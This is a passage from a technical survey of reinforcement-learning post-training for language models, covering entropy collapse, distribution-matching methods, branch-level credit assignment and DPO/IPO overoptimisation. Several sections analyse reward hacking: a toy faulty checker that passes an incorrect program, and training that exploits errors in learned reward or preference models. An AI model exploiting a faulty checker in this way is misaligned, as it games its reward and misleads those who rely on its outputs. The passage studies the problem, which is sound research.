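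The four programs show part of the reason. With β = 1, the optimum under the usual penalty KL(π‖π0) gives A a probability of 0.356 and the passing programs a combined 0.644. Under the reversed penalty KL(π0‖π), these probabilities are 0.368 and 0.632, by a formula that Huang and colleagues derive. Both optima leave B 2.5 times as likely as C. If the reference model used one valid method a thousand times as often as another, both penalties would preserve that ratio. Small differences in reward can widen it. Under the usual penalty with β = 0.01, scoring 0.05 more than another response multiplies a response's relative odds by about 150.

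A network that cannot reach the optimum may concentrate on even fewer responses. The ideal model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives only correct responses, in the same relative proportions as the reference model. When no setting of the parameters produces this distribution, a small β pushes training towards models that succeed by repeating a few safe answers.

Suppose, for example, that a network can learn to answer B every time, or to spread its answers over B, C and D in the reference model's proportions but with a 5% chance of answering A. Always answering B has a reward of 1 and a KL divergence of 1.39 from the reference model. The varied model has an expected reward of 0.95 and a divergence of 0.70. When β is below about 0.07, always answering B is the better choice because its extra reward outweighs its larger KL penalty.

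Sampling noise can narrow a model's outputs even when every response earns the same reward. Huang and colleagues studied a procedure in which a model repeatedly trains on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every response. Each update changes the model, even though the average update is zero. Take a model that answers heads or tails with equal probability, and suppose each update raises the probability of the sampled answer by 0.1. The probability of heads becomes 0.6 or 0.4, which still averages 0.5, but the entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. The next sample comes from the changed model, so nothing pulls the probability back to 0.5, and the losses of entropy accumulate.

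Huang and colleagues prove that the expected entropy falls at every such step when entropy is concave along the possible updates. Entropy also fell in an experiment that gave every response a reward of −1, although that reward mostly penalises common responses. In their RL runs, advantage estimates that reduce the noise slowed the decline. These results are good evidence that noise contributes to narrowing, but the experiments do not measure how much it contributes relative to the other causes.

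A model's entropy can fall during training even if its correct answers stay as varied as before. In the models that Huang and colleagues trained, wrong responses had several times the entropy of correct ones, so replacing wrong responses with correct ones lowers the total. They therefore propose a penalty on KL(π⁺‖π0⁺), the divergence between the trained model's correct responses and the reference model's. It penalizes changes in the relative proportions of correct responses, but not a shift from wrong responses to correct ones. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH problems, this conditional penalty gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much variety. Training without any penalty did better on problems like those in the training set but collapsed on much harder ones.

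### Trajectory balance

A tilted distribution is difficult to match directly, because its normalising constant Z is a sum over every possible response. Trajectory balance avoids computing the sum. The method comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a reward. Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution gives

log Z + log π(y) − log π0(y) − r(y)/β = 0.

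This equation must hold for every response, and Z is the same for all responses to a prompt. Training samples a response, computes the left-hand side and minimises its square. With β = 1 and log Z = 0.523, the untrained toy model has an error of +0.523 on A and −0.477 on each passing program. The update lowers the probability of A, raises the probabilities of the passing programs, and shrinks as the errors approach zero.

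In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied this loss to reasoning models, using a small additional network to predict log Z from the prompt. They reported average gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on mathematics. They also divided the log-probabilities by the response's length, because the original loss produced exploding gradients on responses of up to 8,000 tokens. This division changes the target. If every response had 1,000 tokens, the modified loss would reach zero at a tilted distribution whose β is a thousand times smaller, which is almost exactly the success-conditioned distribution.

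The additional network turned out to be unnecessary. When *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) replaced its predictions with random numbers, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks went from 35.6% to 36.2%. This is probably because, with fresh samples, log Z acts like the baseline in an ordinary policy gradient, so changing it doesn't change the expected update. GFlowRL instead estimates log Z from the average over the group of responses already sampled for each prompt, and clips unusually large errors.

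*DISA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates Z before RL starts. A much larger model generates eight responses to each prompt, and the estimate weights each response by its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the larger model. A small network learns to predict these estimates and stays fixed during RL. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same six benchmarks and asked a language model to rate the variety of solution strategies from 1 to 5.

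| Method | GFlowRL paper: accuracy | GFlowRL paper: diversity | DISA paper: accuracy | DISA paper: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.0% | – | 23.4% | 3.90 |
| PPO | 32.0% | 1.15 | – | – |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1.21 | 32.8% | 3.02 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | – | – | 29.3% | 2.97 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 2.64 | 33.2% | 3.40 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 3.93 | – | – |
| DISA | – | – | 33.5% | 3.72 |

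The distribution-matching methods lead on both measures in both papers, but the size of the lead is uncertain. FlowRL beats GRPO by 3.2 points in one paper and 0.4 in the other. GRPO's diversity rating is 1.21 in one paper and 3.02 in the other, with almost the same accuracy, so the ratings clearly depend on the judge or the set-up, and only their order within each paper is informative. In the DISA paper, the untrained model has the highest diversity rating, so the distribution-matching methods also reduce variety, but less than reward training does.

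Much of GFlowRL's accuracy comes from the clipping, and removing it lowers accuracy to 37.0%. On a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, GFlowRL scored 83.4% after 30 training steps, while GRPO scored 82.4% after 100. FlowRL failed to converge on that model.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, DISA reached an average of 65.5%, which is 16 points above GRPO but less than 3 above GSPO, another reward-maximising method. When Wang, Chen and colleagues replaced the 235-billion-parameter model that estimated Z with a 4-billion-parameter one, DISA's average dropped to 37.1%, which they attribute to noisier estimates. The random numbers in the GFlowRL experiment were harmless, but they were also small. A large error in log Z gives all responses to a prompt large errors of the same sign, so the update raises or lowers the probabilities of correct and incorrect responses together. These effects cancel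 on average but add a lot of noise to any single batch.

### Targets for the mix of outputs

A developer can rarely assign a probability to every possible response, but can easily set targets for categories of response, such as a fifth of answers in each of five languages. MaD-RL, a method from Meta, trains towards such targets. It samples a group of responses to a prompt, sorts them into categories and compares each category's share with its target. Differentiating the chosen divergence with respect to a category's probability gives a reward for every response in that category. The table shows the rewards that Kulkarni and colleagues derive, with values for a category with a 20% target.

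| Divergence | Reward | Actual share 5% | Actual share 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | target − share | 0.15 | 0.195 |
| Forward KL | target/share − 1 | 3 | 39 |
| Reverse KL | log(target/share) | 1.39 | 3.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log(mean of target and share / share) | 0.46 | 1.51 |

The squared-distance reward follows the same principle as the rule Arabi and colleagues used for coins and dice. It barely increases as a category becomes rare, whereas the forward-KL reward grows without limit.

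Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer two sets of mathematics problems in five natural languages and programming contest problems in five programming languages. Supervised training first made every language reasonably common. RL for correctness alone then shifted the model mostly to Chinese on one mathematics set, Spanish on the other and Python on the contests. With MaD-RL, the model stayed close to an even split between languages on all three datasets.

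A harder target excluded two of the five languages (Python and C++ in the programming task) and split responses equally among the other three. Reverse KL fitted this target best on every dataset. On the programming task, its median Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target was 0.006, compared with 0.095 for squared distance. Forward KL had done best in a simpler experiment without a correctness reward, so neither direction of KL is always better.

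Controlling the mix reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 points compared with training for correctness alone. Some of this loss comes from requiring programs in languages the model writes less well. Like other on-policy methods, MaD-RL cannot reward a category that is missing from a group of samples, and in some runs a requested category fell below 2% of responses.

### How closely trained models follow the target

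Accuracy and a judge's diversity rating do not measure whether a model has learned its target distribution. Xun and colleagues tested this directly for the success-conditioned distribution. In their benchmark, a response succeeds if it has a particular feature, often an unwanted one such as profanity, because they aim to study rare misbehaviour. They sampled a billion short responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and labelled them automatically, which gave them exact samples from the target for 21 tasks. The feature's frequency in the original model's responses ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten across the tasks.

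One study compared Khalifa's method, two later variants, GFlowNet training and several other methods with a simple baseline, which sampled from the original model until there were enough successes and then fine-tuned it on those. None of the methods matched the target closely while using little compute. With the same compute, the specialised methods were almost never better than plain fine-tuning, mainly because they found too few successes to learn from on tasks where success was rarest.

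Plain fine-tuning needed about a million model calls to catch up with methods that only wrote prompts or adjusted the model's internal activations, and even then its fit to the target could be poor. On one profanity task, the forward KL from the target was still 3.1 after 3.7 million calls. This means that a typical response from the target was about 22 times less likely among the trained model's successful responses than under the target.

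These tasks use a very small model and are harder than most reward training, where a checker often accepts a good share of the samples. However, longer responses make a close fit harder because the divergence adds up over tokens. The GFlowRL paper reports that FlowRL also missed a known target in an artificial test, producing nearly uniform samples after 500 steps when the target had three separate peaks. A stated target therefore describes the direction of training better than it describes the resulting model.

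### Whether a target is reward in another form

Any target can be turned into a reward. Suppose a developer wants the toy model to give B and C 45% each, and A and D 5% each. The inverse formula that Rafailov and colleagues used sets the reward for each program to β log(target/π0). With β = 1, the rewards are −2.48 for A, 0.59 for B, 1.50 for C and 0 for D. The optimum of KL-penalised training on these rewards is exactly the target. If a target gives some responses zero probability, as the success-conditioned distribution does, either their rewards must be infinitely negative or β must shrink to zero.

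The objection is especially strong for trajectory balance. With fresh samples and without length normalisation, the expected gradient of its squared loss is −2/β times the gradient of "expected reward minus β times KL", so FlowRL and KL-penalised RL then have the same objective. *Beyond Mode Collapse* similarly argues that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL and can therefore still be mode-seeking. FlowRL's gains over PPO and GRPO must come from other choices, such as the strength of the KL term, the length normalisation or the clipping, and the published comparisons do not isolate the effects of these choices.

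In other cases, the choice of target changes which model counts as best. Plain expected reward is the same for a model that always answers B and one that divides its answers among B, C and D. A target distinguishes between them. The equivalent rewards above can too, but they depend on β and the reference model, as the scores for the coin flip do. MaD-RL's rewards change throughout training as the model's mix of outputs changes.

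The direction of the divergence also matters when a network cannot reach the target exactly. The earlier example compared a model that always answers B with a varied model that has a 5% chance of answering A. If the fixed target is the reference model's success-conditioned distribution, the model that always answers B has an infinite forward KL because it never produces C or D, while the varied model's forward KL is 0.05. Minimizing forward KL therefore selects the varied model, while reward training with a small β selects the one that always answers B.

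Estimating forward KL to a fixed target requires samples from the target, whereas reverse KL needs only samples from the model in training. If the reference model succeeds with probability p, collecting each target sample from it takes an average of 1/p attempts. MaxRL uses the current model's successes instead, but its target then changes with the model, and the noise in each update can accumulate.

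None of these methods adds information about which programs are right. D passes the faulty checker, so it keeps its 12.5% share of the success-conditioned distribution. Huang and colleagues' conditional penalty would even protect that share.

Training for more variety can make incorrect outputs more common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that training moves the model towards producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the toy case, this would give B, C and D a third each. D, the incorrect program, would rise from 12.5%, and only two-thirds of the model's programs would be correct.

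## Success probabilities at each branch of a response

The success-conditioned distribution reweights whole responses, but a response may run to thousands of tokens, only a few of which may decide whether it succeeds. GRPO does not distinguish these tokens from the rest. A finer-grained method estimates how each step changes the chance of success.

### Conditioning one choice on success

Let s be a partial output and a a possible next step, such as a token, a line of reasoning or an agent's action. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, define two probabilities:

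- h(s) is the chance of success if the model continues from s.
- q(s, a) is the chance of success if the model takes step a at s and then continues as usual.

Averaging q(s, a) over the model's own choices of a gives h(s). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model took step a, given that it went on to succeed:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · q(s, a) / h(s).

In the four-program example, the checker passes 0.25/0.85 = 29% of programs that open with a loop (step u) and all programs that open with a lookup table (step v). The success probability h is 0.40 at the start. Conditioning on success lowers the probability of u from 0.85 to 0.625 and raises that of v from 0.15 to 0.15 × 1/0.40 = 0.375. At the second step, the same rule leaves only B after u and keeps the two-to-one ratio of C to D after v. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives the success-conditioned distribution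 over whole responses.

The rule treats every checker result as correct. Programs that open with v always pass, but only two in three of them are correct. With an exact checker, the probability of v would rise to 0.286 instead of 0.375.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) writes the same rule as π(a | s) · (1 + A/h), where A = q − h is the ordinary advantage of the step. Step v has an advantage of 0.60, so the rule multiplies its probability by 1 + 0.60/0.40 = 2.5.

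Zhao and colleagues also calculate the benefit of changing a single choice. If the model draws one step from π⁺ and then continues as before, its new chance of success is the average of q² under π, divided by h. Subtracting h gives

gain = (variance of q) / h.

The gain is never negative, and it is zero when all available steps are equally good. In the example, the gain is 0.0635/0.40 = 0.16, so the pass rate rises from 0.40 to 0.56. Correctness rises half as much, from 0.35 to 0.43.

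When the model only writes text, applying the rule at every step leaves only passing responses. When an agent's environment responds at random, one update is not enough to reach an optimal policy. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that success conditioning converges to an optimal policy for a broad class of such problems.

### Dividing the final score among the steps

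The change in success probability at each step is a natural measure of that step's credit. *OPPO* (2026) points out that these changes add up to the final reward minus the probability of success at the start. The table applies this to the four programs.

| Response | Credit for the first step | Credit for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.11 | −0.29 | −0.40 |
| B | −0.11 | +0.71 | +0.60 |
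| C | +0.60 | 0 | +0.60 |
| D | +0.60 | 0 | +0.60 |

B's opening gets a small negative credit even though B passes, because most programs that open with a loop fail. The incorrect program D gets the same credits as C.

These credits produce the same average update as giving every token its response's total. Under that scheme, step u would get −0.40 whenever A appeared and +0.60 whenever B did. Weighted by how often each appears, that averages −0.11, the same as the credit in the table. Knowing the branch probabilities removes noise, so training needs fewer samples to estimate the same update direction.

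Process reward models also score the steps of a response. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes them as "fundamentally a credit assignment mechanism" that splits up the final reward. That description fits a model trained to predict success from each partial output. It fits less well when people label whether each step is valid, because their labels can contain information that the final check lacks. For example, a reviewer could reject D's lookup table even though it passes the tests. A step's validity can also differ from its success probability, since a model may often recover from an invalid step and often fail after a valid but difficult one.

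If training adds up a positive score for every plausible step, the model can increase its reward by writing more steps. Exact changes in success probability don't have this weakness, because the outcome fixes their total. According to *Reward Under Attack* (2026), developers increasingly use process reward models, but researchers have studied their weaknesses much less than those of models that score whole responses.

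### Estimating the probabilities

The most direct way to estimate h(s) is to sample several continuations of the partial output s from the model and count how many succeed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that this gives unbiased advantages for individual tokens without a second network. Repeating the procedure after each candidate step estimates q(s, a).

The estimates are noisy. With eight continuations after step u, the standard error is 0.16, more than half of the true value of 0.29. Eight is realistic, and *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for SPO-chain, one of its comparison methods. Separating a 60% branch from a 50% branch by two standard errors takes about 200 continuations of each.

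These methods also require a lot of sampling. Sampling eight continuations at each of ten evenly spaced points in one response produces 80 continuations, or about as much text as 40 full responses. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), such methods can learn in fewer gradient steps than GRPO, but the extra generations they need take a lot of compute. A fair test should therefore let GRPO sample more too. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions* includes this control, replacing the continuations with additional complete attempts.

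*ProbePO* (2026) reduces the computation by sampling continuations at only a few points. It then moves credit between the segments of a response while keeping the average advantage per token at its GRPO value. The paper reports consistent gains over GRPO with three models on six benchmarks. *TPPO* (2026) avoids extra sampling by training a network to predict success from each partial output, as PPO does. Accurate predictions are difficult because the network has to learn them from final scores alone, on texts of thousands of tokens.

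### Branching from earlier successes

Zhao and colleagues developed TriGRPO, a tree method for agents that work through many turns. They tested it mainly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away.

1. The model makes eight independent attempts.
2. When an attempt succeeds, the method stores the states it passed through and the action it took in each.
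3. When another attempt at the same task reaches a stored state and chooses a different action, the method copies that attempt up to this point. The copy takes the stored action, and the model continues from there without help. The original attempt carries on with its own choice.
4. Each unguided attempt gets its GRPO advantage plus a historical term. This term compares its result with a running average of earlier results on the same task and on similar tasks.
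5. Each branch gets its own result minus that of the original attempt, which is 1, 0 or −1. This credit applies only to the actions after the stored one. The model learns the stored action itself by imitation.

In ALFWorld, two states match if the game, the observation and the available commands are identical. The formula for the gain assumes that the match is exact and that the new action comes from π⁺. TriGRPO instead gives priority to the stored action that led to success in the fewest steps, so the formula motivates the method but does not guarantee an improvement.

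The method compares one branch with one original attempt instead of estimating h or q from repeated continuations, so the result is very noisy. If the branch has a 60% chance of success and the original 50%, and the two outcomes are independent, the better branch still gets −1 in a fifth of comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with three random seeds each. The table gives success rates in percent on 128 test tasks.

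| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 72.9 | 77.6 |
| Tree-GRPO, which branches at random | 86.7 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| GiGPO, which compares actions at recurring states | 86.7 | 87.6 | 90.8 |
| TriGRPO | 88.3 | 93.8 | 93.8 |

TriGRPO also used about 15% fewer tokens than GRPO to reach its best score. Each score is the best of 31 checkpoints, chosen on the test tasks, so all are somewhat optimistic. In a single run with a different model family, TriGRPO scored 84.4% and GiGPO scored 87.5%.

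Much of the improvement came from the historical average. Removing it lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 93.8% to 81.9%, while removing the branch credit lowered it only to 89.8%. The historical average still supplies a signal when all attempts at a task have the same result and GRPO's advantages are zero.

The results of a further test are hard to reconcile with the theory of branch probabilities. Zhao and colleagues credited the text before each branch with the average success of its continuations, which is an estimate of h. Success fell to 88.3%, and to a similar 87.5% when they assigned the same credits to the wrong prefixes, so the correct values had no detectable benefit here. They conclude that training should not reward or penalize shared text for what happens after it. In theory, accurate credit for a prefix should help, so the problem may be how the experiment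 added this credit to the existing advantages.

The largest gains were on hard tasks. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model failed all 64 attempts at each of 40 test tasks. It succeeded in 70.6% of attempts at these tasks after training with TriGRPO, and 38.1% after training with GRPO. The model did not train on these tasks, so it must have learned from others that it could sometimes solve.

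### Branching where the outcome is uncertain

TriGRPO can branch only at points that an earlier successful attempt passed through. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (CBPO; Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) looks for branch points anywhere in a response. It trains models to answer mathematics and search questions using Python and web search. CBPO samples six complete attempts at a problem and measures the model's uncertainty about the next tokens every 64 tokens. It then samples up to ten branches from the most uncertain points. Each new branch lowers the priority of branching again from the same attempt or position, which keeps the branches spread out.

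A model may be uncertain between two wordings that lead to the same answer, so uncertainty alone is a poor basis for assigning credit. CBPO therefore measures how much the final rewards vary among continuations of the same prefix. If those continuations succeed with probability h, the variance is h(1 − h), which is highest at 50% and zero when every continuation has the same result. In the four-program example, the variance is 0.21 after the loop and zero after the lookup table. CBPO slightly enlarges the advantages of continuations from high-variance prefixes and shrinks the others.

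With 16 samples per problem for both methods, CBPO scored 66.0% to GRPO's 62.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-1.7B, and 69.3% to 65.6% with Qwen3-4B. On five search benchmarks, CBPO's average score was about 8 points higher than GRPO's at both model sizes. Its lead over ARPO, which branches only after the model has used a tool, was about 2 points.

The evidence for the credit rule is weaker than the evidence for the whole method. Removing the rule lowered Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics average by 3.0 points, more than any other change did. However, at the published settings the rule can change an advantage by at most 10%. The model solved two fewer of the 30 problems in each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the drop. Scores on the three larger benchmarks fell by less than a point.

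*TSBPO* (Yu, Mu and Zhang, 2026) chooses branch points from states in which all the attempts so far have ended the same way. It estimates the chance that a new continuation from each state would end differently, and uses these estimates to divide a fixed budget among the states. If every attempt through a state has failed and a new one has a 20% chance of success, four continuations have a 59% chance of producing at least one success. The method then compares each continuation with its siblings. One success worth 10 points among five equally long siblings would get an advantage of +8, and each failure would get −2.

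| | TriGRPO | CBPO | TSBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it branches | At a state from an earlier success, when the model picks another action | At points where the next tokens are uncertain | At states where all outcomes so far agree |
| Sampling budget | 8 full attempts per ALFWorld task, at most 12 endings | 6 full attempts and up to 10 branches per problem | 90 full attempts and 120 continuations per round, over 15 ALFWorld tasks |
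| Matched comparison with GRPO | 93.8% against 72.9% (ALFWorld, 3 billion parameters) | 66.0% against 62.1% (mathematics, 1.7 billion) | None |

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TSBPO reached 97.8% on familiar ALFWorld tasks, 96.6% on unfamiliar ones, and 81.1% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Yu and colleagues list GRPO scores of 72.8% and 56.8% for comparison, but the gap doesn't measure the benefit of branching. The GRPO scores come from another paper, and each configuration had only one training run. Yu and colleagues' own model had also learned from successful GPT-5.6-sol transcripts before RL began, and already solved about 66% of familiar ALFWorld tasks.

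Branches can be useful even without a comparison of their success rates. *EgoVine* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained small planning models in simulated households built from annotated video. When an attempt went wrong, a search program looked for actions that would still complete the task, and the model learned these repairs by supervised training. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, supervised training that included repairs raised success from 63.6% to 79.6%. A later policy update raised it only to 81.1%, or five more successes in 338 attempts. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from the new demonstrations.

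### What access to prefixes can achieve

All these methods require the ability to return to a chosen partial output. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) proves that this ability can make an exponential difference.

The proof uses a model with one hidden path of H tokens. At each step on the path, the model gives the path's next token a slightly higher probability than the others. After one wrong token, all tokens are equally likely and reveal nothing about the path. A learner that always starts from the beginning can learn about later steps only by following the path that far by chance. Seeing the model's full probabilities along each sample does not remove this obstacle, since they cover only the prefixes that the sample visited.

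A learner that can return to a prefix has a much easier task because it needs to go only one token further each time. It samples many next tokens at the start, keeps the most common one, and then does the same from the longer prefix.

Suppose a path has 100 tokens, there are two possible tokens at each step, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.6. Rege's bounds imply that about 38,000 single-token samples from chosen prefixes are enough to recover the whole path with 95% confidence. If every sample has to start from the beginning of the response, it can take at least 3 × 10²¹ samples just to distinguish, with two-thirds reliability, between two paths that differ in their last token.

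Rege extends the result to training on expected reward with a KL penalty. The reward, the penalty and the set of allowed models stay the same, and only the access to the reference model changes. With chosen prefixes, one reward check and a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to H log H are enough to find the exact optimum. With fresh samples only, the number required grows exponentially with H. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

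- On one difficult prompt, a single complete response earns the reward.
- The reference model slightly favours the right token along almost the whole path and gives no guidance elsewhere.
- The learner knows the opening tokens of the rewarded response and the general structure of the problem.
- The number of reward checks has a fixed limit that does not grow with H.

The result is a worst case that Rege built to isolate the value of access, and it doesn't imply an exponential gain on ordinary tasks. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can already query any prefix. In the first hidden-path example, choosing the most probable token at every step would find the path.

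The theorem also concerns the model's next-token probabilities, not its chance of eventual success, which limits what it implies for branch success probabilities. In the lock with 128 dials, setting the first dial correctly makes random guessing on the others 32 times as likely to succeed, but the chance is still far too small to detect by sampling. If no sampled continuation succeeds, every estimate of h and q is zero, and branch sampling cannot provide the step-by-step feedback that would get a model past the base-model barrier.

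Returning to a prefix is easy when the model only writes text, but an agent may already have sent an email or changed a database. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs exact state matches and an environment that can be reset.

### Probabilities that change during training

A branch success probability describes only one version of the model. Suppose training teaches the toy model to avoid the off-by-one error, so that programs opening with a loop pass 90% of the time instead of 29%. The lookup table's advantage over the loop shrinks from 71 points to 10, but an estimate stored before the update would still push the model strongly towards the lookup table. TSBPO reduces the weight of old results at each state by 10% per round when it decides where to branch, and it calculates credit only from new outcomes. Its predictions still overestimated the chance of finding a different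 outcome on WebShop.

*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a failed attempt to reward an intermediate step according to its effect on the result. The paper's reward model, Branch-and-Rethink, judges pairs of responses in two turns. It first picks a few criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems. It then examines those problems and chooses the better response. "Branching" here means selecting criteria, not sampling several continuations of a prefix, but the problem of assigning credit is similar.

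The team tried giving the first turn its own reward, equal to the difference in reward with and without that turn. This nearly doubled the computation, and the signal was so infrequent and erratic that it destabilised training. When a step rarely changes the verdict, most of these differences are zero, so the signal is likely to be sparse. A single reward for the correct final choice, with a check on the format, worked better. The experiment suggests that single noisy comparisons are unreliable, but it does not show that well-estimated credit for each step would fail.

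### Credit for the same reward

The branch success probabilities h and q are the probabilities that the checker will give a reward of 1, so they change if the checker changes. When used as advantages, they divide the final reward among the steps without changing the average update. The methods above therefore assign credit for reward rather than replace it. Repairs found by search do add information, as do human labels for individual steps, but that information comes from the search program or the reviewers.

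Better credit assignment also does not protect against reward hacking. In the toy case, ordinary GRPO has to estimate the value of the lookup table from about three samples in twenty. With accurate branch estimates, it is immediately clear that every program that starts with the table passes, and training can then reinforce the opening that leads to D with less noise.

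## Learning from comparisons and demonstrations without a reward model

Estimating branch probabilities requires a checker, and none exists for much of what people want from a language model. Developers may instead have comparisons, in which someone preferred one response to another, or demonstrations, which are examples of good responses. InstructGPT was trained using a reward model fitted to comparisons. Several newer methods train the language model without first fitting a reward model.

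### Direct preference optimisation

DPO fits the language model to the comparisons directly. It puts the inverse formula for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model, where the term with Z cancels. For a winner w and a loser l, the predicted preference is then

P(people prefer w to l) = σ( β log(π(w)/π0(w)) − β log(π(l)/π0(l)) ).

DPO minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over a fixed set of comparisons, and it needs no sampling during training.

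Suppose someone prefers program B to program A in the four-program example, and β is 1. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the model predicts that either program is equally likely to be preferred. A gradient step of size 1 raises B's logit by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.5. The predicted preference for B rises to 73%, and the probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.393, 0.445, 0.108 and 0.054. The next step is only about half as large, because DPO scales each update by the probability the model gives to the wrong preference. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this scaling could cause the model to degenerate. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue.

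### The implicit reward and overoptimisation

A model trained with DPO is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, β log(π/π0), so any error in that reward is also an error in the model's behaviour.

The loss depends only on the responses people compared. After the step above, B is 1.13 times as likely as A. A model that assigned probabilities of 0.039 to A, 0.045 to B and 0.916 to D would have the same loss. Its implicit reward for D would be 2.9, although people never compared D with another response.

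In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a single comparison in a small artificial environment, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made both compared sequences less likely, including the preferred one. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a theoretical example of the same effect, in which DPO extrapolates wrongly to responses outside the data.

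The 2024 experiments also covered summarisation, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of β and GPT-4 as the judge. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell with all three losses. In runs with a weak KL constraint, the win rate often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The formula d(a − b · log d), which Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, also fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

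Developers cannot easily spot the peak from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting comparisons had little or no relation to the quality of the model's summaries. A falling probability for preferred responses is also an unreliable warning. Training usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on those responses, so moving away from that model tends to lower their probability. Win rates at first improved while it fell.

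### A limit on the gap

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to preferences that look unanimous. If everyone in the data prefers B to A, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when the gap between their rewards is infinite. The optimal policy then gives A zero probability, however large β is. Such data are common even when people disagree. A pair judged only once always looks unanimous, and if 80% of people prefer B, three randomly chosen people will all choose it 51% of the time.

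A separate reward model suffers less from this, because developers regularise it and it never reaches infinite scores. DPO loses that protection. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), their alternative, maximises the chance of beating a fixed set of comparison responses, minus the KL penalty. That chance cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. The resulting loss for each comparison is

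( log(π(w)/π0(w)) − log(π(l)/π0(l)) − 1/(2β) )².

With β = 1, IPO's ideal gap in the log-ratios is 0.5. Training raises the odds of B against A from 0.42 to 0.69 and then stops, whereas DPO would keep raising them. In the summarisation experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β, and it showed almost no overoptimisation with a model of 6.9 billion parameters.

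IPO has the same problem with responses outside the data, since its loss also constrains only the ratio between compared responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the KL divergence between the IPO-trained policy and the reference policy can be unbounded when the comparisons cover only some of the possible outputs.

### Preferences without scores

IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption but still scores each response by its chance of beating the comparison responses. In the preference cycle where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two-thirds of the time, a response's score depends on what it is compared with. Against a model that answers X 60% of the time, Y 30% and Z 10%, Z has the highest score, 55%, because it usually beats X, the most common answer. If training then moved the model entirely to Z, Y would have the highest score.

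*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the opponent part of the problem. A preference function p(y ≻ y′) takes two responses and gives the probability that people prefer y, without assigning either a score of its own. Two copies of the model then play a game in which each tries to produce the preferred response while staying close to the reference model. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique. At the equilibrium, both players use the same model, which satisfies

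π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp( p(y ≻ π)/β ),

where p(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π. The formula resembles the tilted distribution, except that the model appears on both sides.

Without a KL penalty, the solution for the cycle gives each response a probability of one-third. Each response then wins half the time on average, because it ties with itself, beats one of the others two-thirds of the time and beats the other one-third of the time. With the penalty, and a reference model that answers X, Y and Z 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the equilibrium probabilities are about 60%, 17% and 22% at β = 0.1, and about 36%, 30% and 34% at β = 0.01.

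An equal mixture does not make users happier on average than always answering X, because in both cases a third of the answers are the user's first choice, a third the second and a third the last. The mixture only ensures that no other policy would win a majority against it, and that no group of users gets its last choice every time.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that IPO leads to this game's Nash equilibrium if the current model generates each pair of responses and a preference model labels it. DPO with pairs from the current model generally has a different optimum. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, in practice, developers first fit the preference model to human comparisons and then look for the equilibrium. The preference model is therefore still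 a learned proxy, and training can exploit its mistakes.

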